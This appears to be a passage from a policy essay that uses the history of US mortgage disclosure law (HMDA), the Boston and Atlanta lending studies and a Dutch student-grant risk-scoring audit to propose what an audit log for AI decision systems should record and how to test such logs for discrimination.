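The expansions came about fourteen years apart, and each answered an objection lenders had been making for much of that time. The 1989 change required Congress to act, but the 2002 change needed only a Federal Reserve rule and still came thirteen years after the previous amendments. Giving a regulator the power to add fields is therefore not enough to keep a record up to date. An AI audit law could also set dates by which the regulator must review the list of fields and publish its reasons if it leaves the list unchanged. According to Fishbein and Essene, HMDA does not require Congress to conduct such reviews, although the Federal Reserve reviewed its own rules from time to time.

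How a field is defined can matter as much as whether it is required. Lenders had to report the income they "relied on" in the decision, which can differ from the applicant's actual income. Some lenders in Hartford, for example, would not reliably count overtime. If such a lender left out a family's overtime and turned them down, the application-level record would show a low income, and a researcher who controlled for income would conclude that the refusal was reasonable. The researcher would need both income figures to find the discrimination.

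The list of outcomes can be similarly misleading. A lender could record an application as approved and made, approved but not accepted, denied, withdrawn, or closed as incomplete. One of the redlining methods on Governor Walker's list was to delay the appraisal until the buyer gave up. The lender would record that application as withdrawn, so anyone who counted only denials would miss the tactic.

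### Subprime lending and the missing price

A subprime mortgage is a loan at a higher than usual interest rate, in principle for a borrower with a weaker credit record. Automated credit checks and deregulation helped this market grow quickly in the 1990s. HMDA's record, designed in 1975 to detect people who could not get a loan, had no field for the price, so it listed cheap and ruinously expensive mortgages alike as loans made.

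This made an apparent improvement in lending to minorities hard to interpret. Fishbein and Essene cite an analysis in which home purchase loans to African Americans rose by 91 per cent between 1993 and 1999, and those to Hispanic borrowers by 121 per cent, against 33.5 per cent for white borrowers. Some of that growth surely came from fair loans to families whom lenders would once have refused. But some borrowers with good credit scores were paying subprime rates, and consumer groups suspected that lenders were steering them into subprime loans. Nobody could tell from the HMDA record how much of the growth came from such loans.

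Researchers had to rely on the federal housing department's list of lenders that specialised in subprime loans or in loans on factory-built homes. They counted every loan by a subprime specialist as subprime. This method missed subprime loans by mainstream lenders, so it probably understated the size of the market. Researchers also couldn't use it to find out what any particular borrower paid.

The 2002 rule filled only part of the gap. Lenders had to report a loan's price only if its annual percentage rate, which combines interest and fees, was at least three percentage points above the rate on a comparable government bond (five points for a second mortgage). With the bond at 4 per cent, a lender had to report the price of a first mortgage at 7.5 per cent but not of one at 6.5 per cent. Two neighbours with the same finances could therefore pay 5 and 6.5 per cent without the difference appearing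 in the record. When the first figures, for 2004, showed that minority borrowers more often had the expensive loans, lenders could answer that the record left out credit scores.

Fishbein and Essene claim only that the lack of relevant public data may have made it harder for regulators and analysts to spot what was going wrong. A missing data field does not by itself explain the crash, since the price data came out in 2005, a couple of years before the market collapsed, and did not prevent it.

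Still, the omission was avoidable. Governor Walker's list in 1975, before HMDA existed, included higher interest rates and closing costs. In 1978 McKinney and Pap recommended that lenders report interest rates, fees, repayment periods and down payments, because worse terms were an early sign of redlining. Anyone drafting a record for AI decision systems should expect the same shift from refusing people to offering them worse terms. A tenant-screening score may lead a landlord to demand a double deposit, and hiring software may put one group of successful candidates on worse shifts. If the outcome field holds only "yes" or "no", an auditor will count all of these people as successes.

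### Lenders outside the law

Independent mortgage companies made the gap in prices worse because HMDA did not cover them for more than its first decade. As banks withdrew from an area, these companies moved in with government-insured loans. McKinney and Pap thought the ratio between the two kinds of lending would be an excellent indicator of redlining, but no one could calculate it because the companies did not report their loans. Nearly half of the lenders in their study agreed that the companies should report, generally because the lenders had to report themselves and thought everyone else should too.

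In 1989 Congress applied the reporting requirement to larger mortgage companies. The original test was $10 million in assets, which suits banks better than mortgage companies because a company that sells its loans soon after making them can lend a great deal while holding few assets. In 1992 the Federal Reserve extended coverage to smaller companies that met either an asset test or a test of how much they lent.

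The Federal Reserve screened the 2004 data for lenders with statistically significant racial or ethnic gaps in loan prices and identified about 260. According to Fishbein and Essene, independent mortgage companies made up almost half of that list but only about a fifth of all reporting lenders. Under the 1975 rules, the Federal Reserve would have had no data from these companies to screen. A price gap is a reason to look more closely at a lender, but it does not prove discrimination.

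We still don't know what share of mortgage companies report, because no complete list of them exists. An AI audit law could easily have the same problem. A regulator would need a register of who uses AI decision systems to tell which deployers have failed to report, and the obvious way to build one would be from vendors' customer lists.

HMDA requires lenders to report, but it has never required reports from the companies that sell credit scores. Regulation C now requires the lender to report the credit score it relied on, the name and version of the scoring model, and the name and result of any automated underwriting system. These entries are the closest the mortgage record comes to describing software. Regulators can see from them which product a lender used, but the lender usually cannot explain how the product works, and the company that can explain it does not file a report.

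### What reporting costs, and how small is too small

Lenders have objected to the cost of HMDA since the 1975 hearings, and reliable figures are still scarce. A CFPB notice (2026) estimates the burden at 1,510,960 hours a year for 136 respondents, or 11,110 hours each, which is equivalent to five or six people working full time. The 136 are presumably the large institutions for which the CFPB itself is responsible, not all the lenders that report, of which there were 8,388 in 2008. A small bank would need far fewer hours, but it would also have far fewer loans over which to spread the cost of software and training.

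The cost of adding a single field is even harder to find out. Many lenders buy their reporting software, and Fishbein and Essene note that vendors may be unwilling to reveal what an addition costs. A cruder way to judge the burden is to ask the lenders themselves. In Cleveland in 1977, slightly more than half of the lenders opposed letting the Act expire, though they had just paid to set up the reporting.

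The usual answer to the cost objection is to exempt small lenders. According to the CFPB, a bank, savings association or credit union does not have to collect data in 2026 if it had assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025. The CFPB raises this limit each year with inflation. Until 1997 the limit was $10 million, according to the CFPB's notice for 2026. A lender is also exempt unless it made at least 25 ordinary mortgages, or opened at least 200 lines of credit, in each of the two preceding years.

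Exemptions on this scale lose surprisingly little. Fishbein and Essene give figures for 2008, when the asset limit was $37 million:

| Type of lender | Share that reported | Share of that type's mortgage dollars they held |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks | 55.7% | 93% |
| Savings institutions | 70.9% | 94.1% |
| Credit unions | 25.4% | 92.5% |

The exemption spared three-quarters of credit unions from reporting and left 7.5 per cent of the money lent out of the data. But the gaps are uneven. Lenders with no office in a metropolitan area are also exempt, so the data can have almost no loans from a rural town. High national coverage is little help to someone studying a neighbourhood whose main lender is exempt.

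The present administration wants to exempt more lenders. In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (2026), that tells the CFPB to consider raising the asset limit for "smaller banks", which it defines as those with less than $100 billion. It does not name a new limit. The current one is $59 million, and one near $100 billion would leave only the very largest banks in the data. According to the order, compliance costs have driven banks out of mortgage lending, but it gives no figure for HMDA's part in this. An early follow-up, a July request for comment described in the National Law Review's *CFPB Seeks Comment on Changes to Mortgage Disclosure and Rescission Requirements* (2026), dealt instead with closing documents, the right to cancel a loan and reverse mortgages.

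The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Civil Rights Groups Oppose Proposed Changes* (2019) objected to an earlier set of similar proposals because they would leave many lenders out of the data and make the remaining data less reliable.

The CFPB has already narrowed a similar reporting requirement for small-business loans. Dodd-Frank required lenders to report applications for these loans, which the neighbourhood groups had wanted HMDA to cover in 1975. In its 2025 proposal, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB said it was reconsidering which lenders, loans and data points to cover. It issued the final rule on 1 May 2026. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the rule lowers the revenue limit for a "small business" from $5 million to $1 million and drops five fields, including the reasons for refusal and the price of the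 loan. Lenders must comply from 2028.

The CFPB presents the new rule as a modest start that will grow, as HMDA did. Starting small lets lenders learn the system and gives opponents less to fight. But HMDA data did not include loan prices until 28 years after the first disclosure statements, and many expensive loans went unexamined in that time.

### What an AI decision log would hold

Proposals for AI in lending mostly provide only part of what an auditor needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* recommends putting online mortgage lenders under HMDA, which would produce data on the outcomes of applications. It also recommends requiring firms that supply lending software to show their decision models to a bank's examiner on request. Both recommendations are reasonable, but an examiner who has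 the model still needs to know where the bank set its cut-off and when its staff ignored the score, and HMDA has no field for either.

A decision log with one line for every person considered would join the two halves. The fields below are based on what went wrong with the mortgage record.

| Field | Who normally holds it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every person considered, under a unique number | Deployer, or the vendor if it runs the application site | Nobody can calculate a success rate |
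| The information the system used about the person | Vendor | A misread CV looks like a weak candidate |
| System version and settings | Vendor for the version, deployer for its own settings | Nobody can re-run the decision |
| Score or rank | Vendor, often with a copy at the deployer | The software's part in the decision disappears |
| Cut-off in force that day | Deployer | The same score can mean yes in May and no in June |
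| Human override, in either direction | Deployer | An auditor blames the software for what staff did, or the reverse |
| Outcome and terms | Deployer | A bad offer counts as a success |
| Date of each step | Both | Delay looks like withdrawal |

Firms are most likely to neglect the override field. If a hiring tool places 100 men and 100 women just below the cut-off, and managers override it to interview 20 of the men and 5 of the women, an auditor who sees only the scores will find nothing wrong. An auditor who sees only the final interview list will find a gap and may tell the employer to replace the software, which would not help because the managers' overrides caused the gap.

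Tools that rank candidates may have no formal cut-off. The effective cut-off is the lowest-ranked candidate whose entry a recruiter opened, so the log has to record which entries recruiters opened. Scores also need a label. Credit-scoring companies use different methods, and Fishbein and Essene mention a proposal to record where a person stands relative to the population instead of the raw score. A log that mixes scores from two vendors, or from two versions of one product, would need a similar measure.

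Storing these records is probably inexpensive because software produces most of the entries as it runs, although deployers will object to the cost of the whole requirement. Matching a vendor's scores to an employer's hiring decisions is harder, and may go as badly as matching lenders' addresses to census tracts did in 1975. The matching is easy if the vendor assigns each person a number at the start and the deployer keeps it to the end. Without that number, matching the records two years later may be impossible if the vendor has deleted the inputs and the employer has changed its personnel system.

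HMDA puts the reporting duty on the lender, which suggests making the deployer responsible for the complete record. Only the deployer knows the final outcome, and it is the party the applicant dealt with. But it cannot report what the vendor refuses to hand over, so a law that binds only the deployer will produce incomplete records, with the missing fields withheld as trade secrets. The vendor needs its own duty to keep its fields for a set period and to supply them.

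Small deployers need different treatment from small lenders. A rule modelled on HMDA's limits would exempt a landlord with twenty flats because he makes few decisions. But his screening company may score a very large number of tenants for thousands of landlords like him, and if they are all exempt, its product will never appear in the data. It would be better to base the reporting threshold on how many people a system scores across all its customers. For systems above the threshold, the vendor could compile the log, and the small landlord would only have to tick a box to say whether he let the flat to the applicant.

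### People who drop out before they count

The rates calculated from the log depend on when it starts. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a firm. Its software forwards 150 of the men and 50 of the women to a recruiter, who interviews 30 men and 10 women. If the firm counts as applicants only the people the recruiter saw, men and women both have an interview rate of 20 per cent. If it counts everyone who applied, the rates are 6 per cent for men and 2 per cent for women. The firm can report equal rates without falsifying anything if it defines an applicant as someone the recruiter considered.

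Firms would also have a reason to screen people before the log begins. If it begins with a completed application, it won't cover a chatbot that asks about work permits and weekend shifts and ends the conversation when it gets the wrong answer. The chatbot does the same job as the Hartford loan officer who talked to buyers before they could apply. The 2026 executive order asks the CFPB to consider excluding "inquiries" from HMDA, and an AI law that copied this exclusion would leave such a chatbot unexamined.

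A drafter can avoid relying on a single definition of an applicant. The law could require firms to start a record when a system first uses information about a person to sort or reject them, and to note the last stage that person reached: answering the screening questions, starting the form, finishing it, receiving a score, or having a human read the application. An auditor could then calculate the rate from any of these stages and see where a group drops out. This would add many short records for people who answered two questions and left, but the law could let firms keep less information about them than about others.

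Some recruiters use software that searches millions of online profiles and contacts a few of the people it finds. The rest never applied and do not know that anyone considered them. A full record of every person would be far too large and rather intrusive, so a law can probably require no more than a count, by demographic group, of the people the software scored and the people it contacted.

People who never saw the advertisement are even harder to record. The Federation of American Scientists worries that online lenders may target poorer postcodes with costly loans, and an employer could also show a vacancy mainly to young men. Neither the deployer nor the vendor of the scoring software can list the people who missed the advertisement. But the deployer knows what audience it requested, and the advertising platform knows roughly who saw the advertisement, so the file for each vacancy or loan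 offer could include both facts.

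## Recording race and other protected groups

An auditor with a log of every applicant can see where people drop out, but she can't tell whether Black applicants or women drop out more often unless the log records race and sex. Choosing the groups was fairly easy for home loans, because the campaigners had accused lenders of avoiding Black and racially changing areas, and the Fair Housing Act already forbade discrimination by race. When the figures came out, people argued about what caused the gap between Black and white borrowers, but hardly anyone disputed that it was the right one to measure.

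Agreeing on the comparison beforehand also helps avoid mistaking a chance gap for a real difference in treatment. If an analyst compares twenty pairs of groups that a lender treats identically, using a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty, she should expect about one false alarm. A lender can fairly object to a gap found by searching in this way, but it is harder to object to one found in a comparison agreed on in advance.

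Congress had dropped applicants' race from the 1975 bill, so researchers matched each tract's loans with census data on the race of its residents. Fishbein and Essene report that amendments in 1980 required federal regulators to publish tables for every metropolitan area, with tracts grouped by race, income and age of housing. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* found that white middle-income tracts got mortgages at five times the rate of comparable Black tracts. The *Detroit Free Press* found a threefold gap in Detroit.

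But a tract's racial make-up doesn't reliably show who borrowed there. Suppose half the residents of a tract are Black, and a lender makes 20 loans there, all to white newcomers. The tract total would suggest that the lender was serving a mixed neighbourhood. The 1989 amendments fixed this by adding race to the record of each application. The first such records, for 1990, showed that lenders refused minority applicants two to three times as often as other applicants with similar incomes.

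### How lenders ask, and who doesn't answer

The CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003* requires lenders to ask every applicant's ethnicity, race and sex and to explain that the law requires the question in order to detect discrimination. The applicant may refuse to answer. If the applicant refuses in person or on a video call, the lender must infer the answers from appearance or surname and note on the record that it did so. If the applicant refuses in an application made by post, by telephone or online without video, the lender reports that the applicant did not provide the information.

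Applicants choose from two broad ethnic categories and five racial ones, and only the applicant can choose a narrower label, such as Cuban or Vietnamese. Applicants may choose more than one category, so analysts have to decide where to count someone who ticked both Black and white. Two analysts can therefore get different refusal rates from the same file.

A bigger problem is missing data. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), which campaigns for fair lending, estimates that more than 12 per cent of borrowers give no race (Del Castillo 2024, *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans*). Race is also missing for 90 per cent of loans that lenders sell, because the rules let the buyer leave it out. This mostly hampers people who study the buyers, since the original lender still has to report the borrower's race.

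Analysts used to presume that people who gave no race were mostly white. NCRC now thinks they are more diverse than that and leaves them out of its calculations. This choice can reverse a finding. According to NCRC's *Mortgage Market Report Series Part 2*, Hispanic borrowers took out 17.7 per cent of the 2024 home purchase loans with known race and ethnicity, above their 16.8 per cent share of American adults. If 12 per cent of all loans lacked this information and none of those went to Hispanic borrowers, their true share of loans was about 15.6 per cent, below their share of adults.

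Analysts can safely leave out applications with no recorded race only if the gaps are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a lender refuses 40 of 100 Black applicants, and its staff record the race of all 60 it approves but only 20 of those it refuses. The file then shows 20 refusals among 80 Black applicants, so the refusal rate appears to be 25 per cent when it is really 40.

Lenders cause some of the missing answers. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Bank of America to pay $12 million because it had routinely failed to ask applicants the demographic questions and then reported that they had declined to answer. The CFPB also found that half of lenders had the information for at least 94.3 per cent of their records, while the worst tenth left it out 4.4 times as often as the typical lender. In 2022 more than 7,000 loan officers reported no answer on at least 95 per cent of their applications,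 and it is unlikely that so many officers had applicants who nearly all declined to answer.

An AI audit law could use the same check by requiring each deployer to publish the share of its records with demographic data left blank, broken down by outcome. It should probably not copy the rule about video calls. If hiring software had to guess a candidate's race from her face, the employer would get information she had chosen to withhold, and the guess might be wrong.

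### Credit where lenders may not ask

Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice* explains that Regulation B bars lenders from asking about race or ethnicity unless HMDA's rules require it. Regulation B also has its own monitoring rule for loans on the borrower's main home. A bank can therefore know a mortgage applicant's race but generally may not ask when the same customer applies for most other consumer credit, such as a credit card. Small-business credit will soon be another exception. NCRC reports that the CFPB's 2026 rule keeps the requirement to collect data on the race of a firm's owners.

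The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, at least when the lender never meets the applicant. It also leaves the lender without the data to check whether its credit model turns down more Black applicants than white ones. Most lenders estimate race instead. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their models. Many of them described one method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, as the industry standard. Lenders had been nervous about collecting race data from customers, and they took a CFPB paper on the method as assurance that regulators would accept an estimate.

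### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The method starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide between racial groups. It then adjusts that split according to where the person lives:

P(Black | surname, tract) = P(Black | surname) × P(tract | Black) ÷ the sum of P(group | surname) × P(tract | group) over all groups

P(Black | surname) is the share of people with that surname who are Black. P(tract | Black) is the share of all Black residents who live in that tract, which is different from the share of the tract's residents who are Black.

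For example, a person might have a surname split evenly between Black and white people and live in a tract that holds 0.04 per cent of all Black residents and 0.01 per cent of all white residents. Multiplying the surname share by the tract share gives 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 for Black and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for white. The first product is 80 per cent of their sum, 0.00025, so the estimated probability that the person is Black is 80 per cent. If the two tract figures were reversed, the estimate for someone with the same surname would be 20 per cent.

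The estimate therefore depends heavily on the address, and the method tends to miss Black people in mostly white suburbs. It also assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live, which is doubtful for recent immigrants, who often settle near one another. The tract figures also describe residents rather than applicants. If white people in the example tract were twice as likely as Black people to apply for the loan, the right estimate would be 67 per cent.

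These errors can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. An auditor has two groups of 100 applicants. Each applicant in the first group has an estimated 80 per cent chance of being Black, and each in the second has an estimated 20 per cent chance. The estimates are right on average. She counts everyone in the first group as Black and everyone in the second as white.

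| | Black applicants | White applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as Black | 80 | 20 | 58% |
| Counted as white | 20 | 80 | 82% |

She finds a gap of 24 points when the real one is 40, because each of her groups contains people from the other. The method can also overstate the gap. Suppose a lender is harsh on everyone in a few poor, mostly Black tracts and treats applicants alike elsewhere. The method identifies Black applicants mainly in those tracts and misses those who did well in the suburbs, so the gap looks wider than it is. A lender that also makes home loans can check which error it has by running the method on its mortgage applicants and comparing the estimates with the races they reported.

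An auditor of hiring or tenant-screening software could use the same estimate if the log kept names and addresses. But the estimate doesn't help with testing for disability or religion. Even lenders, with decades of practice, mostly test for race and sex. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms had little interest in working out how to test for other groups because regulators seemed satisfied.

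### When nobody knows which group to check

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch government agency DUO disadvantaged one group of students with a scoring rule that did not mention the group. DUO paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. Some students claimed it while living at home, so DUO gave students a risk score to help staff decide whom to investigate. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the whole rule, which is simple enough to work out by hand. It gave points for age and for living close to one's parents, then multiplied them by a factor for education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from her parents typically scored 78 on one of those courses, which counted as high risk, but 52 at university, which did not.

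Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents, so investigators following the rule checked them more often. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and announced €61 million in compensation.

The first outside audit, by an organisation called Algorithm Audit, relied on figures for students' origins from the national statistics office. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work there, then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without those figures. Their clustering method works as follows:

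1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Pick the cluster whose members' outcomes vary most, where the outcome is whether the rule rated a student high risk.
3. Split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance from their parents stay together.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough, then return to step 2 until no cluster can be split further.

A procedure that searches for differences will find apparent ones even where none exist. The researchers showed this with invented data in which all the clusters were alike. The search still produced gaps, but they vanished when the researchers measured the same clusters on records the search had not used. For the real audit, they therefore set aside a fifth of the students for testing, and they applied a stricter standard of proof because they were testing several clusters at once.

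They ran the search on 214,599 students from 2014 and only afterwards used the official figures to estimate how many in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
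| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences also appeared among the students they had set aside. In the data for 2019, when far fewer university students were eligible, two clusters showed a similar pattern. The rule rated 46 per cent of one cluster high risk, and an estimated 36 per cent of that cluster had a non-European background. The corresponding figures for the other cluster were 17 and 14 per cent.

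This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The search sorted students by the same three characteristics that the rule used, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents scored high. Anyone with the scoring table could have seen that. The finding became evidence of discrimination only when combined with the statistics office's data on students' origins. The method should be more useful for a machine-learning model that nobody can read like a table, but the Dutch case doesn't test that.

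The worst-off cluster was also a poor proxy for the group the rule had harmed. About 41 per cent of its members had a non-European background. By the paper's percentages, it held only about a third of all students with that background, fewer than the middle cluster held.

For these reasons a cluster is only a lead. Suppose a search of hiring records finds that software gives low scores to people with two-column CVs because it misreads the layout. No law protects these people as a group, though the employer would surely want to fix the fault. But if an advice service for disabled jobseekers had been handing out a two-column template, the same cluster could be evidence of disability discrimination. Similarly, part-time workers in Spain are not a protected group, but in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found that a pension rule that disadvantaged them was indirect sex discrimination because more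 than 80 per cent of them were women.

A search can also miss groups that are small or scattered. The researchers set a minimum cluster size of 5,000 students in the 2014 data, so a smaller group could not have formed its own cluster. The method also would not find deaf applicants if they were spread across every age, course and postcode.

An audit law could require auditors to make fixed comparisons for the groups named in discrimination law and also search for other groups with unequal outcomes. A group found in one year's search could be added to the fixed comparisons the next year. If the gap appeared again, the deployer could not attribute it to the auditor searching until she found one, because the second test would be on new people.

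### Objections to collecting the data

Some people want lenders to stop recording race altogether. America First Legal's *Petition to Rescind Rule Collecting Race and Sex Information*, which the CFPB received on 12 January 2026 (Orrick, 2026), argues that the data expose applicants to discrimination by anyone who sees the information and put pressure on lenders to balance their lending by race and sex. It also argues that a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious university admissions removed the constitutional basis for collecting the data.

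The first argument is strongest for online lenders, who would not otherwise see the applicant. Many lenders already manage the risk internally by letting only a separate compliance team see race data. But an engineer told Black and colleagues that developers could be instructed to change a model without being allowed to see the test results, and so did not know how to fix it. One institution gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could deduce the customers' race.

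The second argument, about merit, also supports recording race. A lender that refuses creditworthy Black borrowers because they are Black is not lending on merit either, and without records of race nobody can find the pattern. The constitutional argument relies on a 2023 case about using race to choose students, which differs from recording race to check a decision. The petition's reply is that officials use the data to direct public investment, but this objection applies to one use of the data and need not rule out collecting them.

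The petition also argues that HMDA requires lenders to disclose information about race only if they already have it. On that reading, a lender could avoid disclosure by never asking. The petition's objection to visual observation is stronger, because the practice overrides an applicant's decision not to answer. A new law could accept the refusal, which would leave more entries blank.

On cost, NCRC replies that the standard mortgage application form already contains most of the fields HMDA requires, so lenders would collect them anyway. The CFPB has not ended the collection, and in February 2026 it sought to extend the collection's approval. But lenders may soon have less reason to estimate race for other loans. The rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B had an effective date of 21 July 2026, and Mayer Brown (2026) reports that two non-profit organisations and two companies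 that sell fair-lending analysis and other compliance services have brought a legal challenge to it.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception where such data are "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear how the two laws interact. This uncertainty gives cautious deployers a reason not to collect the restricted data.

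The Dutch audit avoided the problem because neither DUO nor the auditors needed to know any student's origin. The statistics office calculated the totals in its own secure system, rounded them to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors could only estimate the make-up of each cluster, but that was enough to show whom the rule affected most. The United States has no comparable population register, so an American audit law would need another way to keep the data apart from the decision. Applicants could, for instance, report their race on a separate form that goes straight to an independent body, marked with the number that identifies them in the deployer's log.

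## Testing whether a gap in outcomes is discrimination

An auditor who has each applicant's race and result can calculate how much more often a lender refuses Black applicants than white ones, but she can't tell why from that information alone. Applicants differ in debts, savings and credit history, so a lender that applied the same standards to everyone could still refuse one group more often. As researchers got better mortgage data from 1988 onwards, the part of the gap they couldn't explain shrank.

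### Atlanta's neighbourhoods, 1988

Bill Dedman's study for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used the old HMDA totals, so he could compare neighbourhoods but not applicants. Dedman (1988), in *How study of home loans in metro Atlanta was carried out*, describes how he tried to make the comparison fair. He kept only census tracts with a median income between 70 and 122 per cent of the metropolitan figure, and counted a tract as white or Black only if at least 80 per cent of its residents were. He also dropped tracts where the number of houses had grown by 10 per cent or more since 1980, because new estates need many mortgages and most new estates were in white suburbs. This left 39 white tracts, 14 Black ones and 11 integrated ones.

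Dedman (1988), in *Atlanta blacks losing in home loans scramble*, compared how often banks and savings and loans lent in each kind of tract, relative to the number of houses there. In 1984 the lending rate in the white tracts was 4.0 times the rate in the Black ones, and the multiple rose to 4.7 in 1985 and 5.4 in 1986. Bankers replied that fewer homes came up for sale in Black areas. Dedman checked the property records for 16 of the neighbourhoods and found that the bankers were partly right, since homes in the white areas sold twice as often. But banks and savings and loans made 35 per cent of the home loans in the white areas and 9 per cent in the Black ones. The number of sales can't explain that difference, because both figures are shares of the loans made in each area.

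Most of the other loans came from mortgage companies, which were not yet in the HMDA data. The fivefold gap was therefore in bank lending, not in all mortgage credit. George Benston, a finance professor at Emory University, made this objection in *Charges of redlining have little foundation in fact* (1988). He counted about 518 firms offering mortgages in Atlanta, and only 101 of them reported under HMDA. He also pointed out that mortgage companies specialised in government-insured loans with low down payments, which suited buyers with little wealth. That could explain why Black buyers used them more, although lenders told Dedman that these companies commonly charged higher rates than banks.

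Only two lenders gave Dedman figures on their applications by race. Georgia Federal rejected 5 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants in 1987, and Fulton Federal rejected 10 and 36 per cent over three years. These differences are large, but they can't produce a fivefold gap in loans. If both lenders approved everyone they did not reject, white applicants succeeded only about 1.2 times as often as Black applicants at Georgia Federal and 1.4 times as often at Fulton Federal. If other banks were similar, most of the gap arose before anyone applied. Brokers in Black neighbourhoods said they often did not send buyers to banks because the banks had not been responsive.

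Four federal agencies then checked the series at the Senate Banking Committee's request. They confirmed the fivefold figure but denied that it proved discrimination, as Dedman reported in *Feds* (1988). They also found that banks had reported more home-improvement loans in middle-income Black neighbourhoods than in white ones, though they doubted that lenders classified those loans consistently. The agencies said that settling the question would require sending Black and white testers with identical finances to the same lenders, but none of them urged anyone to do it.

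### Applications by race, 1989 and 1991

Dedman's sequel, *Blacks turned down for home loans from S&Ls twice as often* (1989), used records of 10 million applications to savings and loans and similar banks between 1983 and mid-1988. It reported that lenders had rejected 23.7 per cent of Black applicants and 11.1 per cent of white ones. Black applicants also withdrew more often and were more likely to get no decision. Overall, 50 per cent of Black applicants got a loan, compared with 65 per cent of white applicants.

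In 85 of the 100 largest metropolitan areas, lenders rejected high-income Black applicants more often than low-income white ones in at least one of five years. In an area with few high-income Black applicants, this could happen in a single year by chance. In 35 areas it happened in at least three of the five years, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The records did not include applicants' debts or credit histories. Barney Beeksma, who chaired the savings and loans' trade association, supposed that lenders were getting more unqualified Black applicants. But he admitted that most people who could not qualify either never applied or were screened out first by a real estate agent. If agents elsewhere screened minority buyers more strictly than white ones, as the Hartford brokers had, the Black families who applied should have been better qualified than Beeksma supposed.

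The Federal Reserve published its first analysis of HMDA's new application-level records in October 1991. The figures below, from American Banker's *Excerpts from Fed study on bias in home lending*, show the percentage of applicants for ordinary home purchase loans whom lenders turned down in 1990.

| Applicants' income | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes | 33.9 | 21.4 | 14.4 | 12.9 |
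| Lowest group | 40.1 | 31.1 | 23.1 | 17.2 |
| Highest group | 21.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 11.2 |

Income affected lending decisions but explained little of the racial gap. Lenders refused Black applicants in the highest income group almost as often as white applicants in the lowest.

Two families with the same income can have very different savings and debts. The Federal Reserve noted that in 1986 Black families held an average of $5,900 in financial assets, while white families held $64,000. It concluded that the HMDA data alone could not show whether lenders treated applicants fairly. Federal Reserve governor John LaWare told reporters that the gap in outcomes "may be discrimination, or it may be something else" (Los Angeles Times, *High Minority Mortgage Denial Rates Found*).

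### Boston, and what the lender knew

Testing whether lenders had discriminated required the information they had used to make their decisions. Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) collected it for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*. They asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about every Black and Hispanic applicant in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. These included debts, savings, credit history, time in the job and the appraised value of the house. They chose the facts after talking to lenders about what affected their decisions.

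The few lenders that tracked the cost put it at about $30 and an hour's work per application, which comes to about $135,000 for the whole survey. That is cheap for evidence of this quality, yet only one somewhat similar study had appeared by mid-1995. Lack of regulators' backing probably held other researchers back more than the cost did.

After removing withdrawn and incomplete applications, the researchers had 3,062 left. Lenders had refused 10.3 per cent of the white applicants and 28.1 per cent of the Black and Hispanic ones, whom the researchers combined because there were too few Hispanic applicants to study separately. They then fitted an equation of this form, where p is the probability of refusal:

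log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = constant + weight × debt ratio + weight × credit history + … + 0.68 × minority

"Minority" is 1 for a Black or Hispanic applicant and 0 for a white one. The 0.68 means that, with everything else in the equation equal, being Black or Hispanic roughly doubled the odds of refusal. How much this raised an applicant's chance of refusal depended on the rest of their file. A white applicant with a 1 per cent chance of refusal would have had a 2 per cent chance if Black. A 10 per cent chance would have become 18 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance would have become 66 per cent.

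The researchers also fitted an equation to white applicants only and used it to predict how many minority applicants lenders would have refused if they had treated them as white. The predicted refusal rate was 20.2 per cent, which left 7.9 points of the actual rate unexplained. The final version of the paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1996, has nearly the same result, according to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020).

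| Comparison | White refusal rate | Black and Hispanic refusal rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates in the final sample | 10.3% | 28.1% | 17.8 |
| 1992 headline: everyone has white applicants' characteristics | 11% | 17% | 6 |
| 1992 second method: everyone has minority applicants' characteristics | 20.2% | 28.1% | 7.9 |
| 1996 version | 20% | 28% | Just over 8 |

The adjusted figures differ mainly in their starting point. By any of them, the lenders were right that the HMDA data exaggerated the problem, because credit history, down payments and similar factors explained more than half of the raw gap. But part of the gap remained after adjustment, contrary to the lenders' claim that these factors explained all of it.

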